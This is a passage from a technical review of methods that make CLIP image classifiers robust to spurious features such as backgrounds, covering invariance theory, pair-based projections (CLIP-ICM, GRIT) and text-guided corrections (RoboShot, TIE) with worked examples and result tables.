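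The condition does not involve the label. Because z_inv is part of z, z determines it exactly, and for continuous factors their mutual information is infinite. The condition therefore holds for any invariant feature, even pure noise. Suppose z₁ in the example were unrelated to the label and b varied between 0.5 and 1. A classifier using z₁ would be right half the time, while one using the ground would be right at least 69% of the time.

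The theorem can also fail when the invariant feature is informative. If b ranges from 0.6 to 1, the classifier z₁ + z₂ has a worst-case accuracy of 87.1%, compared with 84.1% for z₁ alone. The information condition also holds here, and the invariant classifier's risk is constant across environments, as the proof assumes.

The proof has two errors. It uses the data processing inequality to conclude that z_inv contains nearly all of the information that z has about the label, but the inequality shows only that z_inv can't contain more than z. Later, the proof needs a lower bound on the ordinary classifier's error under shift, but the lemma it cites, from Ben-David and colleagues, gives an upper bound. A large difference between two environments means that some classifiers do much worse in one of them, but the ordinary classifier may not be among them.

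A working condition has to compare the label information lost by dropping z_var with the harm z_var can do in the worst environment. In the example, dropping z_var lowers accuracy by eight points, and the harm depends on how low b can go. Song and colleagues' experiments may still show that their projection helps, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will.

### GRIT's assumptions

*GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) uses invariant pairs in a similar way but proves a different kind of result. It estimates the directions in which pairs differ most, removes them from the embeddings, and then trains a linear classifier. It assumes only that the embedding has a stable subspace S, not that the embedding recovers the hidden factors of the world. If z_S is the component of an embedding in S, then P(y | z_S) is the same in every source and target environment. The directions orthogonal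 to S form the unstable subspace U.

The assumption allows the stable features to become more or less common. For example, cows with unusual outlines may appear more often in the target. It does not generally allow the mix of species to change while each species looks the same, for the reason given above. A stable subspace also need not be useful. If class frequencies never change, even a subspace with no features satisfies the assumption.

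For any linear classifier with weights w, Bai and colleagues bound the risk R_q in the target environment by

R_q(w) ≤ R_p(w) + C_br(w) + E|w · Δ|

Risk is the average logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·w·z)), which is about 0.69 when a model gives both labels equal probability. R_p is the risk in the source environment, where the labelled training data come from. C_br is the effect of a change in how often the stable features take each value. Δ is the difference that remains between source examples and hypothetical target examples with the same label and stable features, and it lies entirely in U.

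In the two-feature example, let b change from 1 to −1. The stable feature z₁ keeps its distribution, so C_br = 0, and the ground feature moves by 2. The best source classifier has weights (2, 2), a source risk of 0.19 and a target risk of 1.34. The bound on its target risk is 0.19 + 4 = 4.19, which is very loose. A classifier with weights (2, 0) ignores the ground feature and has a risk of 0.36 in both environments, as the bound predicts. Although the bound can be loose, it correctly shows that the danger comes from putting weight on unstable directions.

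This inequality also applies to a two-class zero-shot classifier whose score is the dot product of the image embedding with a multiple of the difference between the two classes' text embeddings. The classifier is vulnerable to the extent that this difference has a component in U.

### GRIT's target-risk bound

In practice U is unknown. Let k be the number of pairs, d the dimension of the embedding, r* the true dimension of U, and r the number of directions removed. If r is at least r*, the trained classifier w_r satisfies the following bound with probability at least 1 − η:

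R_q(w_r) ≤ R*_S + C_br(w_r) + L·‖(P_r − P_r*) w*_S‖ + C·B

B = (√ν + ν)·√(D/k) + ν·D/k, with D = d + log(1/η)

R*_S is the source risk of w*_S, the best classifier that uses only stable features. Song and colleagues' theorem lacks this term. If the stable features are pure noise, R*_S equals 0.69, and the bound guarantees nothing better than guessing. Bai and colleagues also do not claim that their classifier always beats an ordinary one.

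C_br has the same meaning as before. No projection can remove it, because it comes from the features that the classifier is supposed to use. For example, if the target contains many animals seen from behind, their outlines may be equally informative in principle but still harder to classify.

The third term accounts for removing too many directions. P_r and P_r* are the projections onto the r and r* directions with the largest pair differences, and L measures the size of the embeddings. The term is zero if r = r* or if the best stable classifier does not use the extra directions. Otherwise, the term grows with the weight this classifier places on them.

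The last term comes from having few or noisy pairs. Two photographs of the same bird on different backgrounds may also differ in cropping or sharpness, which adds noise with variance σ² to their difference. The number ν is σ²/g, where g is the strength of the weakest unstable direction among the pairs. With d = 512, η = 0.05 and an invented ν of 0.1, B is about 0.79 for 256 pairs and 0.16 for 4,096. Once k is large, halving the error takes four times as many pairs. Bai and colleagues prove that in some cases this rate cannot be improved for their method, up to a constant factor. The factor C grows with the size of the shift and of the classifier's weights and includes an unspecified constant, so the bound describes how the error scales but cannot be used to predict accuracy.

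Because ν depends on the weakest direction, variety among the pairs matters as well as their number. Even thousands of pairs give a small g if they vary the background strongly but a second object barely at all. If r is too small, at least r* − r unstable directions remain. Bai and colleagues show that, for any classifier that uses these directions, the risk can be arbitrarily high depending on the target environment.

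Their analysis assumes that the pair noise averages zero and is equally strong in all directions. Under this assumption, the unstable directions always have the largest expected differences. Noise in real embeddings is unlikely to be so even, since Crabbé and colleagues found that a few components of robust CLIP embeddings are much larger than the rest. Suppose the pair differences have a variance of 4 along the background direction and 0.5 along the direction of a second object, both unstable, and 1 along a stable direction such as the car's shape. Removing the top two directions deletes the background and the shape but keeps the second object, and using more pairs makes this outcome more certain.

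An alternative to projection is to keep all the directions and penalise the classifier for scoring the two members of a pair differently. Bai and colleagues bound the target risk of this approach too. With penalty strength λ, part of their bound is

(λσ²/2)·‖w*_S‖² + ρ² / (8λ(g + σ²))

where ρ is the size of the shift. A stronger penalty reduces the dependence on unstable features but also suppresses useful ones, since noise makes the pairs differ in every direction. Even at the best λ, these two terms add up to σρ‖w*_S‖ / (2√(g + σ²)), which does not shrink as the number of pairs grows. The corresponding term for projection does shrink. This favours projection when pairs are plentiful and noisy, although a comparison of upper bounds cannot prove that one method is better.

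Bai and colleagues assume that the classifier minimises the true source risk, as if labelled data were unlimited. Their probability statement covers only the randomness in the pairs, not the additional error of a classifier trained on a few hundred labelled images.

### Whether the CLIP objective favours invariant features

The results so far treat the embedding as fixed. Theorists disagree about whether training on image–caption pairs already pushes a model towards invariant features. If it does, a correction would have less to improve.

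Wang and colleagues, who built CounterAnimal, argue that contrastive training on captions doesn't stop CLIP from learning spurious features. In their model, an invariant feature and a spurious one produce both the image and its caption. The encoders are linear, and the contrastive loss is simplified by removing the exponentials. The best solution under this loss is proportional to the covariance between images and captions, so it links grass in the image with the word "cow" if the two tend to occur together.

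They prove that such a model makes many mistakes when the spurious feature indicates the wrong class. For example, suppose the invariant feature has mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, while the spurious feature has mean ±2 and standard deviation 0.5 and almost always agrees with the label in training. With enough data and high-dimensional inputs, the model then misclassifies at least 65.5% of images where the two features disagree and correctly classifies at least 97.7% of images where they agree.

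The setting follows *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (2023), in which Xue, Joshi and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They identified two ways in which contrastive training on captions can be more robust than training on class labels. First, the loss contrasts images within a class as well as between classes, which encourages the model to learn features that vary within a class, such as an animal's posture. Second, when captions for one class describe a feature in detail, the model can apply what it learned about that feature to recognising other classes.

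Wang and colleagues also assume that the invariant feature varies more than the spurious one, the condition that favours within-class contrasts. But their theorem requires the spurious feature to be strong enough to outweigh this advantage. If the invariant feature has mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, the spurious mean must be at least 1.5. A spurious mean of 1 would give a minimum error of about 31% under their formula, but the theorem does not cover that case. Their result therefore applies to images in which the background is a much clearer signal than the animal.

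The two papers also address different questions. Xue and colleagues compare contrastive with supervised training, while Wang and colleagues' theorem covers only the contrastive model. A contrastive model can make many errors on images of cows at the beach and still make fewer than a supervised one.

Wang and colleagues made that comparison experimentally by fine-tuning CLIP models on images from nine object classes. In the training data, 80% of the images in each class had the same background colour, and the test images had the colours reassigned. Fine-tuning with the CLIP loss was no more robust than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, whether the captions named only the object or the background colour too. The captions used one template and nine object names, so they described few features that classes could share. Kempf and colleagues found that CLIP had an advantage over supervised classifiers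 on mixed styles, which is consistent with the idea that classes share features.

In *A Causal Marriage between VLM and IRM from Understanding to Reasoning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues connect CLIP directly to invariant risk minimization. They build on a theorem that encoders trained on unlimited data recover exactly the factors an image shares with its caption. They call these factors invariant, by which they mean common to image and text. If the caption is "a cow on grass", the grass therefore counts as invariant.

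Chen and colleagues deal with this by changing the captions. Their modified objective requires each caption to name the class and the environment, and it deletes the words for the environment. Their equivalence with invariant risk minimization holds for this objective but not for ordinary CLIP training, so their theory doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' claim about the standard objective.

Chen and colleagues' theory conflicts with Song and colleagues' account of the embedding. If the theory is right, an ideal CLIP model discards whatever captions never mention, and its embedding may represent the remaining factors nonlinearly. Song and colleagues need the embedding to contain all the factors in a linear mixture, because a projection can't separate factors that are mixed nonlinearly.

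An image encoder can still learn to rely on grass when "grass" is deleted from the captions, because the grass remains in the photographs. If nearly every photograph captioned "a cow" shows a meadow, an encoder that partly relies on green ground still matches almost all of them correctly. Chen and colleagues' theorem excludes this because it assumes that all combinations of factors occur and that training reaches the exact optimum, where even the rarest cow on a beach has to match its caption perfectly. Wang and colleagues instead let the exceptions become vanishingly rare in training, so relying on the ground barely increases the training loss. Their fine-tuning experiment suggests that the problem can persist even when exceptions are fairly common. One in five training images had a colour other than the usual one for its class, and captions that named only the object did not make the model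 more robust than supervised training.

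## Experiments with invariant subspaces learned from pairs and environments

Researchers tested invariance methods on ordinary image classifiers before anyone applied them to CLIP, and the results were discouraging. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used DomainBed to compare invariant risk minimization and similar methods with ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all the training domains together. With careful tuning, ordinary training did about as well as the best of the other methods. In the ResNet-50 results that Song and colleagues list for comparison, ordinary training also did about as well as invariant risk minimization, averaging 68.9% against 68.5% over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita.

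Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete unless its designers specify how to choose its settings. Tuning a method on the test domain uses labels that would not be available in practice.

### Comparing class averages between environments

These methods train the whole network. Invariant-feature subspace recovery, proposed by Wang, Si and colleagues in 2022, instead takes the features of a trained network as given. It computes statistics such as the average feature vector for each class in each environment, then removes the directions in which these statistics differ between environments. Bai and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their own method.

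In the two-feature example, the average cow has an outline value of 1 and a ground value of b. If b is 1 in one environment and 0.6 in the other, the averages are (1, 1) and (1, 0.6). They differ by (0, 0.4), which points in the ground direction.

With the brightness of the sky as a third feature, the averages are (1, 1, 0.5) and (1, 0.5, 1), and their difference is (0, 0.5, −0.5). Removing that direction leaves the sum of ground and sky, the same misleading combination that made invariant risk minimization fail. A third environment where neither ground nor sky is linked to the label would reveal the missing direction. Each new environment adds at most one direction per class, so this approach needs many environments, with labels for both the class and the environment. Invariant pairs can replace the environment labels.

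### How CLIP-ICM chooses its subspace

Song and colleagues' method, CLIP-ICM, pairs each training image with one copy altered by a randomly chosen augmentation, such as colour jitter or blur. Each text pair consists of GPT-4o's description of an image and its rewritten version of that description. In one example, a painting of a spotted white dog on a brown background becomes digital art with a sky-blue background. Song and colleagues made text pairs for every image in the smaller datasets and for 20% of DomainNet and ImageNet, which cost $162.79 in total.

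The program then compares each original image and caption with both the altered image and the rewritten caption. This gives four pairs per example, two of which match an image with a caption. CLIP's image and text embeddings tend to lie in separate regions of the space, so these mixed pairs also reflect differences between the two encoders that are unrelated to the environment.

Let Z be a matrix with one original embedding per row, and let Δ hold the corresponding pair differences. The columns of A are the m directions to keep, each of length one and at right angles to the others. CLIP-ICM minimises

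‖Z − ZAAᵀ‖² + λ‖ΔA‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the part of the embeddings lost by the projection. The second is the disagreement that remains between the members of each pair, and λ sets its weight.

This problem has an exact solution. Because AAᵀ is a projection, the first term equals ‖Z‖² − ‖ZA‖², and ‖Z‖² does not depend on A. Minimising the objective is therefore the same as maximising

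‖ZA‖² − λ‖ΔA‖² = tr[Aᵀ(ZᵀZ − λΔᵀΔ)A]

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The maximum is reached when the columns of A are the m eigenvectors of ZᵀZ − λΔᵀΔ with the largest eigenvalues. With λ = 0 this is principal component analysis without centring, which keeps the directions where the embeddings are largest.

Suppose the eigenvectors line up with four recognisable features. Each feature's score is its average squared size in the embeddings minus λ times its average squared change within pairs. The values below are invented, with λ = 10 and image pairs made by changing colours.

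| Direction | Size in embeddings | Change within pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal's shape | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Meadow or beach | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Shape of the ears | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Colour | 0.06 | 0.010 | −0.04 |

If m = 2, the method keeps the animal's shape and the background. It drops colour, which the augmentations change, and the ears, which are too small a part of the embedding. The method does not use class labels to make this choice.

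For zero-shot classification, CLIP-ICM projects the class text embeddings as well as the image embedding. A linear probe needs only the projected image embeddings.

### Results on DomainBed

Using CLIP's ViT-B/16, Song and colleagues estimated the projection from the training domains and tested it on the remaining domain. The table gives accuracies (%) for both pair types and for *CLIPood*, which retrains the image encoder.

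| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 96.1 | 82.4 | 71.5 | 34.2 | 56.8 | 68.2 |
| CLIP-ICM with text prompts | 97.7 | 86.2 | 84.6 | 52.5 | 61.1 | 76.4 |
| Linear probe | 96.4 | 78.7 | 81.9 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 74.4 |
| CLIP-ICM with linear probe | 97.8 | 86.6 | 87.1 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 80.6 |
| *CLIPood* | 97.3 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 60.4 | 63.5 | 78.6 |

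Two of the OfficeHome figures are doubtful. The 71.5% for zero-shot CLIP is the accuracy of a smaller ResNet-50 model. Song and colleagues report 81.7% for the ViT-B/16 in their appendix. Using that figure raises the zero-shot average to 70.2% and reduces the gain with text prompts from 8.2 to 6.2 points. The 87.1% for CLIP-ICM with a linear probe doesn't match the four domain accuracies listed beside it, which average 84.6%. Those four are identical to the ones for image pairs alone, so either the 87.1% or the domain accuracies could be wrong. If 84.6% is correct, the overall average is 80.1%.

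Even with these corrections, CLIP-ICM improves on its starting point on all five datasets. With text prompts, well over half of the total gain comes from Terra Incognita, where accuracy rises by 18.3 points. With linear probes, accuracy there rises by 6.3 points, which closes about a quarter of the gap to probes trained at the test location (83.0%). Terra Incognita also accounts for most of CLIP-ICM's lead over *CLIPood*.

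Image pairs alone gave an average accuracy of 74.9% with text prompts, text pairs alone 73.0%, and both together 76.4%. By comparison, naming the test domain in the prompt, as in "a sketch of a dog", raised zero-shot accuracy on PACS from 96.1% to 96.6% and lowered it on VLCS from 82.4% to 78.5%.

### Seen and unseen classes

A linear probe can recognise only the classes in its training data, but a projection can also be used with text prompts for new classes. To test this, Song and colleagues split the classes in half, estimated the projection from images of one half in the training domains, and tested both halves in the held-out domain. The table shows the accuracy on each half, averaged over the domains.

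| Method | OfficeHome, seen | OfficeHome, unseen | DomainNet, seen | DomainNet, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 86.1% | 77.6% | 59.1% | 56.6% |
| *CLIPood* | 89.4% | 78.2% | 65.7% | 58.6% |
| CLIP-ICM | 88.0% | 83.1% | 61.0% | 61.8% |

*CLIPood* does better on the seen classes and CLIP-ICM on the unseen ones. It makes sense that CLIP-ICM retains CLIP's ability to recognise new classes, because it never fits anything to class labels. Oddly, it gains more on the unseen classes (more than 5 points) than on the seen ones (about 2), although its pairs came only from seen classes. The pattern reverses on Terra Incognita, where it gains 22.7 points on seen classes and 15.7 on unseen ones.

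### Tests with ImageNet and more cameras

When Song and colleagues estimated the projection from ImageNet's training images, average accuracy on four shifted sets (ImageNet-V2, -Sketch, -A and -R) rose from 57.2% to 61.4%. But accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly more, from 66.7% to 71.6%. The projection therefore seems to have improved classification in general, and these results show no additional benefit under shift.

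The results on iWildCam are better evidence of robustness. This dataset contains photographs of 182 species from 323 camera traps. Song and colleagues scored linear probes by macro F1, which gives every species equal weight. The projection raised the score from 54.6 to 57.1 at locations like those in training and from 41.4 to 46.1 at new ones. With text prompts, the score at new locations rose from 10.6 to 14.1, which is still very low.

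### Possible reasons for the gains

It is unclear why colour jitter and blur help at a new camera location. Locations differ in vegetation and camera angle, which these augmentations do not change. Lighting also differs between locations, and greyscale conversion may imitate the change from colour photographs by day to grey ones at night, while blur may imitate the motion blur of a moving animal. If the gain comes from invariance, it is probably invariance to lighting and image quality more than to vegetation. Image pairs alone raised accuracy on Terra Incognita to 49.9%. Text pairs, which change the background described in the text, raised it less, to 45.2% in the main results and 48.2% in the appendix.

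The projection may also correct a general preference for certain labels. CLIP's ResNet-50 was right on only 7.7% of the photographs from one camera, where random guessing among the ten classes would get 10%. The projection learned from image pairs raised its accuracy there to 38.8%, but at another camera only from 32.4% to 33.6%. Accuracy below chance suggests that the model kept choosing the same wrong labels at the first camera. A change in the text similarities could fix this without making the embeddings less sensitive to location. Counting how often the model predicts each species before and after the projection would help to test this explanation.

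Linear probes may improve simply because the projection leaves them fewer dimensions. The ordinary probe does worse than zero-shot CLIP on VLCS and DomainNet, which suggests that it overfits the training domains, and a probe with fewer inputs is less able to overfit. Extra training data explains little of the improvement. When Song and colleagues added the altered images to the probe's training data, its average rose only from 74.4% to 74.9%, while using the same images to estimate a projection raised it to 79.0%. The projection therefore matters, but this comparison doesn't show whether the gain depends on which directions it removes.

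The choice of augmentation seems to matter little. On the LabelMe domain of VLCS, Song and colleagues tried seven augmentations, including inverted colours, alone and in combination. Every choice improved on the zero-shot accuracy of 70.1%, with results from 71.4% to 74.4%. A useful control would be a projection with the same number of dimensions and λ = 0, which ignores the pairs, but Song and colleagues tested only values of λ from 10 to one million.

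### Choice of settings and replication

The accuracy of CLIP-ICM depends heavily on λ, and also on the number of dimensions kept. On VLCS, the best results came from keeping about 300 to 350 of the 512 dimensions. Song and colleagues give no rule for choosing either setting. If they chose the values by accuracy on the test domains, the reported gains are too large, a problem Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warned about. The small standard deviations, mostly 0.1 to 0.5 points over five runs, don't rule this out because they reflect only the effect of random seeds.

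More pairs are unlikely to change the results much. On LabelMe, one image pair and one text pair per photograph gave 75.6%, and three of each gave 75.8%.

The researchers who designed the method produced all of these figures. They have released their code, so others can repeat the experiments, ideally with settings chosen only on the training domains. Bai and colleagues' work with GRIT provides separate evidence about projections learned from pairs, although they used different datasets and much more precise pairs.

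### GRIT's procedure

GRIT starts from k invariant pairs and a set of labelled images. It computes the difference δⱼ between the embeddings of each pair and forms the matrix

C = (1/k) · Σⱼ δⱼδⱼᵀ

The r eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues, u₁ to u_r, are the directions in which the pairs differ most. GRIT projects them out of every embedding and then trains a linear classifier on the result. It can use any training objective, and it chooses r using labelled validation images.

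CLIP-ICM also uses how large the original embeddings are along each direction, whereas GRIT uses only the pair differences. GRIT tends to remove fewer directions. For the first two datasets below, Bai and colleagues tried removing between 2 and 24 of the 512 dimensions, while CLIP-ICM worked best on VLCS after removing at least 160. The experiments on ColoredMNIST, Waterbirds and UrbanCars use frozen embeddings from CLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder, without rescaling them to length one. GRIT always trains a classifier, so the results don't measure zero-shot classification.

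### Colored digits and birds

ColoredMNIST contains coloured pictures of handwritten digits, and the task is to tell whether the digit is at least five. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that identifies every digit correctly and ignores colour would score about 75%. Colour matches the label in 90% of the examples in one training environment and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of the test examples. Each of the 256 invariant pairs shows the same digit in both colours.

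For Waterbirds, Bai and colleagues pasted each of 240 birds onto both a land and a water background. Every method trained on the same labelled images, including both versions of these birds, but only the pair-based methods used the pairings. The comparison method, a consistency penalty, penalises a classifier for scoring the two images in a pair differently. The table shows test accuracy for ColoredMNIST and worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, averaged over ten runs.

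| Dataset | Training objective | Without pair method | With consistency penalty | With GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | Ordinary training | 17.0% | 57.2% | 67.9% |
| ColoredMNIST | IRMv1 | 59.9% | 61.3% | 70.3% |
| ColoredMNIST | GroupDRO | 30.9% | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| Waterbirds | Ordinary training | 52.7% | 66.8% | 70.1% |
| Waterbirds | IRMv1 | 47.8% | 77.9% | 78.8% |
| Waterbirds | GroupDRO | 79.8% | 81.7% | 81.9% |

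GRIT raised accuracy for all eight objectives that Bai and colleagues tried on each dataset. With ordinary training, it gained 50.9 points on ColoredMNIST and 17.4 on Waterbirds. This is an easy test of whether the method can find the right direction, because the pairs vary exactly the feature that misleads the classifier at test time. CLIP-ICM's augmentations are not guaranteed to vary that feature.

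Group labels can be more useful than pairs. Sagawa and colleagues' GroupDRO gives more weight to groups with high loss. Without a pair method, it reached 79.8% on Waterbirds, almost ten points more than ordinary training with GRIT. Adding GRIT to GroupDRO raised the result by 2.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 3.1), but GRIT's 0.25-point lead over the consistency penalty is too small to distinguish from zero.

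Results for IRMv1, the practical version of invariant risk minimization, show how much the type of information matters. On Waterbirds, with the two backgrounds as environments, IRMv1 did worse than ordinary training when neither used GRIT, but 8.7 points better when both did.

### Exact removal and a consistency penalty

For a classifier with weights w, the consistency penalty can be written in terms of the same eigenvectors that GRIT uses:

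λ · Σₐ ℓₐ(uₐ·w)²

where ℓₐ is the eigenvalue of uₐ. Suppose the pairs differ with a variance of 4 along the background direction and 0.5 along the direction of the bird's shape, because of small differences in how the images were made. The penalty then discourages the use of the shape one-eighth as strongly as the use of the background. A λ large enough to suppress the background may also suppress the shape. GRIT with r = 1 removes the background completely and leaves the shape alone.

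Exact removal has the disadvantage that it either keeps a direction or deletes it entirely. If the shape had a larger variance than the background, GRIT would delete the shape and keep the background, while the penalty would only discourage the use of both.

GRIT did better than the penalty in 15 of the 16 comparisons on ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds. Bai and colleagues also compared the two methods on handwritten digits with two colour cues, replacing the CLIP embeddings with 96 specially constructed features so that they knew the unstable subspace. The penalty was competitive when pairs were few. With 4,096 pairs, GRIT reached 80.0% and the penalty 71.4%. This agrees with the theoretical bounds, which favour projection when pairs are plentiful and noisy. But they added noise to the pairs that matched their theory's assumptions, and they gave GRIT the correct number of directions to remove,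 which is unknown for real photographs.

### Two spurious features

Removing one spurious feature can make a classifier rely more on another. Bai and colleagues tested this on UrbanCars, where the background and the second object each match the type of car in 95% of the training images. They used 256 pairs. Either all of them changed only the background, all changed only the object, or half changed one and half the other. The table gives accuracy when only the background is misleading, when only the object is misleading, and in the worst of the eight groups.

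| Pairs used with GRIT | Misleading background | Misleading object | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 45.4% | 76.0% | 20.4% |
| 256 background | 88.5% | 68.4% | 56.7% |
| 128 of each | 79.1% | 85.1% | 71.9% |
| 256 object | 53.9% | 94.1% | 43.8% |

Background pairs nearly doubled accuracy on images with a misleading background but lowered it from 76.0% to 68.4% on images with a misleading object. Mixing the two kinds of pairs gave the best worst-group accuracy, although each kind alone gave higher accuracy on images where its own feature was misleading. So someone who knows about the background but not the second object could improve accuracy on the first set of images and reduce it on the second without noticing.

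Changing the background moved the embedding by an average squared distance of 61.0, while changing the object moved it by 16.2. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the object accounts for only about 21% of the total variation, so GRIT may remove many other directions before it finds the object directions.

The choice of r also depended on knowledge of the shift. For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, Bai and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires group labels and examples of the misleading combinations. When they instead weighted the UrbanCars validation groups by how often each occurred in training, mixing the two kinds of pair helped less. For ColoredMNIST, the validation data included a colour environment absent from training.

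### Losing useful features

A method that removes features to achieve invariance can also remove useful ones. *DivIL* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls this over-invariance and defines it as using only a subset of the invariant features that predicts the label as well as the full set in training but not at test time. For example, horns might be enough to recognise every cow in the training data, but a classifier that ignores the rest of the cow's outline would fail on a hornless breed.

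In an experiment with artificial data, Wang, Zhou and colleagues gave a small network eight invariant features and trained it with two invariance methods, IRMv1 and VREx. Some of the invariant features influenced the learned representation much less than others, but this does not show that the network lost information necessary for classification. The features averaged +10 for one class and −10 for the other, with standard deviations of at most 5. Even the noisiest feature alone could therefore identify the class about 98% of the time, and using all eight could improve accuracy only slightly.

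Their ColoredMNIST results are more direct evidence. They tested the trained networks on grey digits, where colour cannot help or mislead. The networks scored 70.7% with ordinary training, 66.7% with IRMv1 and 69.0% with VREx. The invariance penalties, especially IRMv1's, therefore seem to have made the networks somewhat worse at reading the shapes, although IRMv1's result varied by more than two points between runs.

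DivIL tries to prevent this by adding a contrastive loss that teaches the network to tell individual examples apart, which requires more detailed features. On coloured test digits, this raised IRMv1's accuracy from 65.3% to 66.4% and VREx's from 67.1% to 67.5%. Both gains are within about one standard deviation. The gain was larger on a test of logical relations between sentences, where accuracy on text from new sources rose from 55.5% with invariant risk minimization to 59.2% with DivIL. None of these experiments used CLIP, and all of them changed the network's weights.

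Projecting frozen CLIP embeddings carries the same danger, because the classifier cannot recover a direction that the projection removes. When Song and colleagues varied the number of dimensions they kept on VLCS, accuracy fell both when they kept too few and when they kept nearly all. The best number for ordinary photographs may be wrong for camera-trap images, which often show only half of the animal, so a classifier may need features that are redundant elsewhere.

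## Experiments with corrections guided by text or by the model's components

CLIP-ICM and GRIT find the directions to remove by comparing pairs of embeddings. CLIP's text encoder can provide a direction without collecting any pairs. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on the background can embed "a photo with a water background" and use the result as the spurious direction.

This correction works only if the text vector points in the same direction as the change that water makes to an image's embedding. The two directions may differ because CLIP's image and text embeddings are largely separate. The text vector may also reflect the birds and boats that captions mention together with water.

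### RoboShot and PRISM

Adila, Shin and colleagues published RoboShot in 2024. It asks a language model which features are likely to mislead a classifier on a given task and which should help. The text embeddings of the answers supply harmful directions v and helpful directions u, and RoboShot changes each image embedding z in two steps:

z ← z − [(z·v) / (v·v)] v, for each harmful direction

z ← z + [(z·u) / (u·u)] u, for each helpful direction

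The first step is an ordinary projection, and the second doubles the component along u. If there are several harmful directions, RoboShot first makes them perpendicular to one another, so that removing one does not bring back part of another.

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, reuse the second step in their own method. They ask GPT-4o for the visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, then subtract the embedding of one description from that of the other to get u. Their example pair is "water background" and "land background". Amplifying that difference would strengthen the background feature, which the classifier should ignore, so someone needs to check the language model's answers.

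RoboShot needs no labelled images, but it fails if the language model doesn't name the right feature. Yeo and colleagues tested it on generated pictures of men and women at work, where CLIP recognises some occupations much better for one gender. For the ten most affected occupations, the accuracy gap between genders averaged 74.0 points with a ViT-B/16, and RoboShot reduced it only to 65.2. Yeo and colleagues suspect that safeguards kept the language model from naming gender as a source of bias.

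PRISM (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025) also relies on a language model, but it learns the projection instead of computing it from a list of features. The language model writes scene descriptions, and PRISM trains the projection on their embeddings to suppress the link between class and scene. Both methods failed in later tests on UrbanCars.

### Shifting embeddings instead of projecting them

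Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, argue that projection distorts the embeddings too much. Their method, TIE, shifts them instead. Let v_a be the text embedding for background a, rescaled to length one. For every image with that background, TIE computes

z ← z − λ_a v_a

where λ_a is the average of z·v_a over the images with background a. Projection removes each image's own component along v_a, whereas TIE subtracts the same vector from all of them.

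The cow-and-camel example shows the difference. The cow text is at (0.6, 0.8), the camel text is at the opposite point, (−0.6, −0.8), and a cow on sand is at (0.6, −0.8). Suppose the text for sand gives v = (−0.28, −0.96), which points mostly towards sand and slightly towards camels. The cow's component along v is 0.6, so projection subtracts 0.6v and gives (0.77, −0.22). A camel on sand, at (−0.6, −0.8), has a component of 0.936. If the two kinds of photograph are equally common, λ is the average of the two components, 0.768, and TIE moves the cow to (0.82, −0.06). The table shows the dot products with the cow text, where a positive score means "cow".

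| Photograph | No correction | Projection | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on sand | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Camel on sand | −1.00 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Difference | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.72 |

With either correction, the model labels both animals correctly. Projection narrows the difference between the two animals because v contains some information about the animal, while TIE leaves the difference unchanged.

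With two classes, TIE changes the difference between the class scores by the same amount for every image with a given background. This is equivalent to setting a separate decision threshold for each background, and it doesn't change how images with the same background are ranked. Lu and colleagues prove that, if the features are normally distributed, shifting by the average spurious component gives the highest total accuracy over the four groups. But a shift affects accuracy only through the threshold, so many other shifts do equally well, and the proof doesn't show that the shift has to be along the spurious direction.

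They use the same assumptions to compare TIE with RoboShot's projection. Their formula for projection contains an error. When the text direction is perfect, only the animal feature is left, so its weight should not matter, but the formula's accuracy still depends on it. A corrected calculation still supports their main conclusion. In the earlier two-feature example, b is 1 or −1 and the classifier adds the animal and ground features. The text direction has weight 1 on the ground and weight α on the animal, so it is perfect when α = 0. Without a correction, worst-group accuracy is 50%.

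| α | Worst group, projection | Worst group, TIE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| 0.2 | 78.4% | 72.5% |
| 0.5 | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| 0.8 | 56.2% | 73.8% |

Projection does better than TIE when the text direction is accurate, because it removes the random variation in the ground feature as well as its average. Projection's accuracy falls quickly as the direction tilts towards the animal, while TIE's hardly changes. Lu and colleagues tried 36 combinations of background prompts on Waterbirds and found a large advantage for TIE, as one would expect if text directions are usually imprecise.

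TIE's main drawback is that it requires the true background label of every image it classifies. Lu and colleagues therefore offer a second version, TIE-star, in which CLIP predicts the background by comparing the image with the background prompts. A wrong prediction shifts the embedding in the wrong direction. If CLIP misclassifies the sand as grass in the example, and the grass direction is the exact opposite of v, the cow's score falls from −0.28 to −1.00.

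Both versions also need a batch of images to estimate λ, and the estimate can depend on the mix of classes in the batch. Lu and colleagues tested for this on Waterbirds and found no significant difference between the averages for the two kinds of bird (p = 0.78 and 0.40 for two models). They conclude that the averages are equal, but a non-significant test does not establish that.

### Density-aware translation

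Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, add reference images from each group. They write a prompt for every combination of class and background, such as "a photo of a waterbird in land", and divide the image's similarity s to that prompt by a measure of how poorly the image fits the group:

s′ = s / (D + ε)^λ

Here λ sets the strength of the correction, ε is a small constant, and D compares distances among the reference images:

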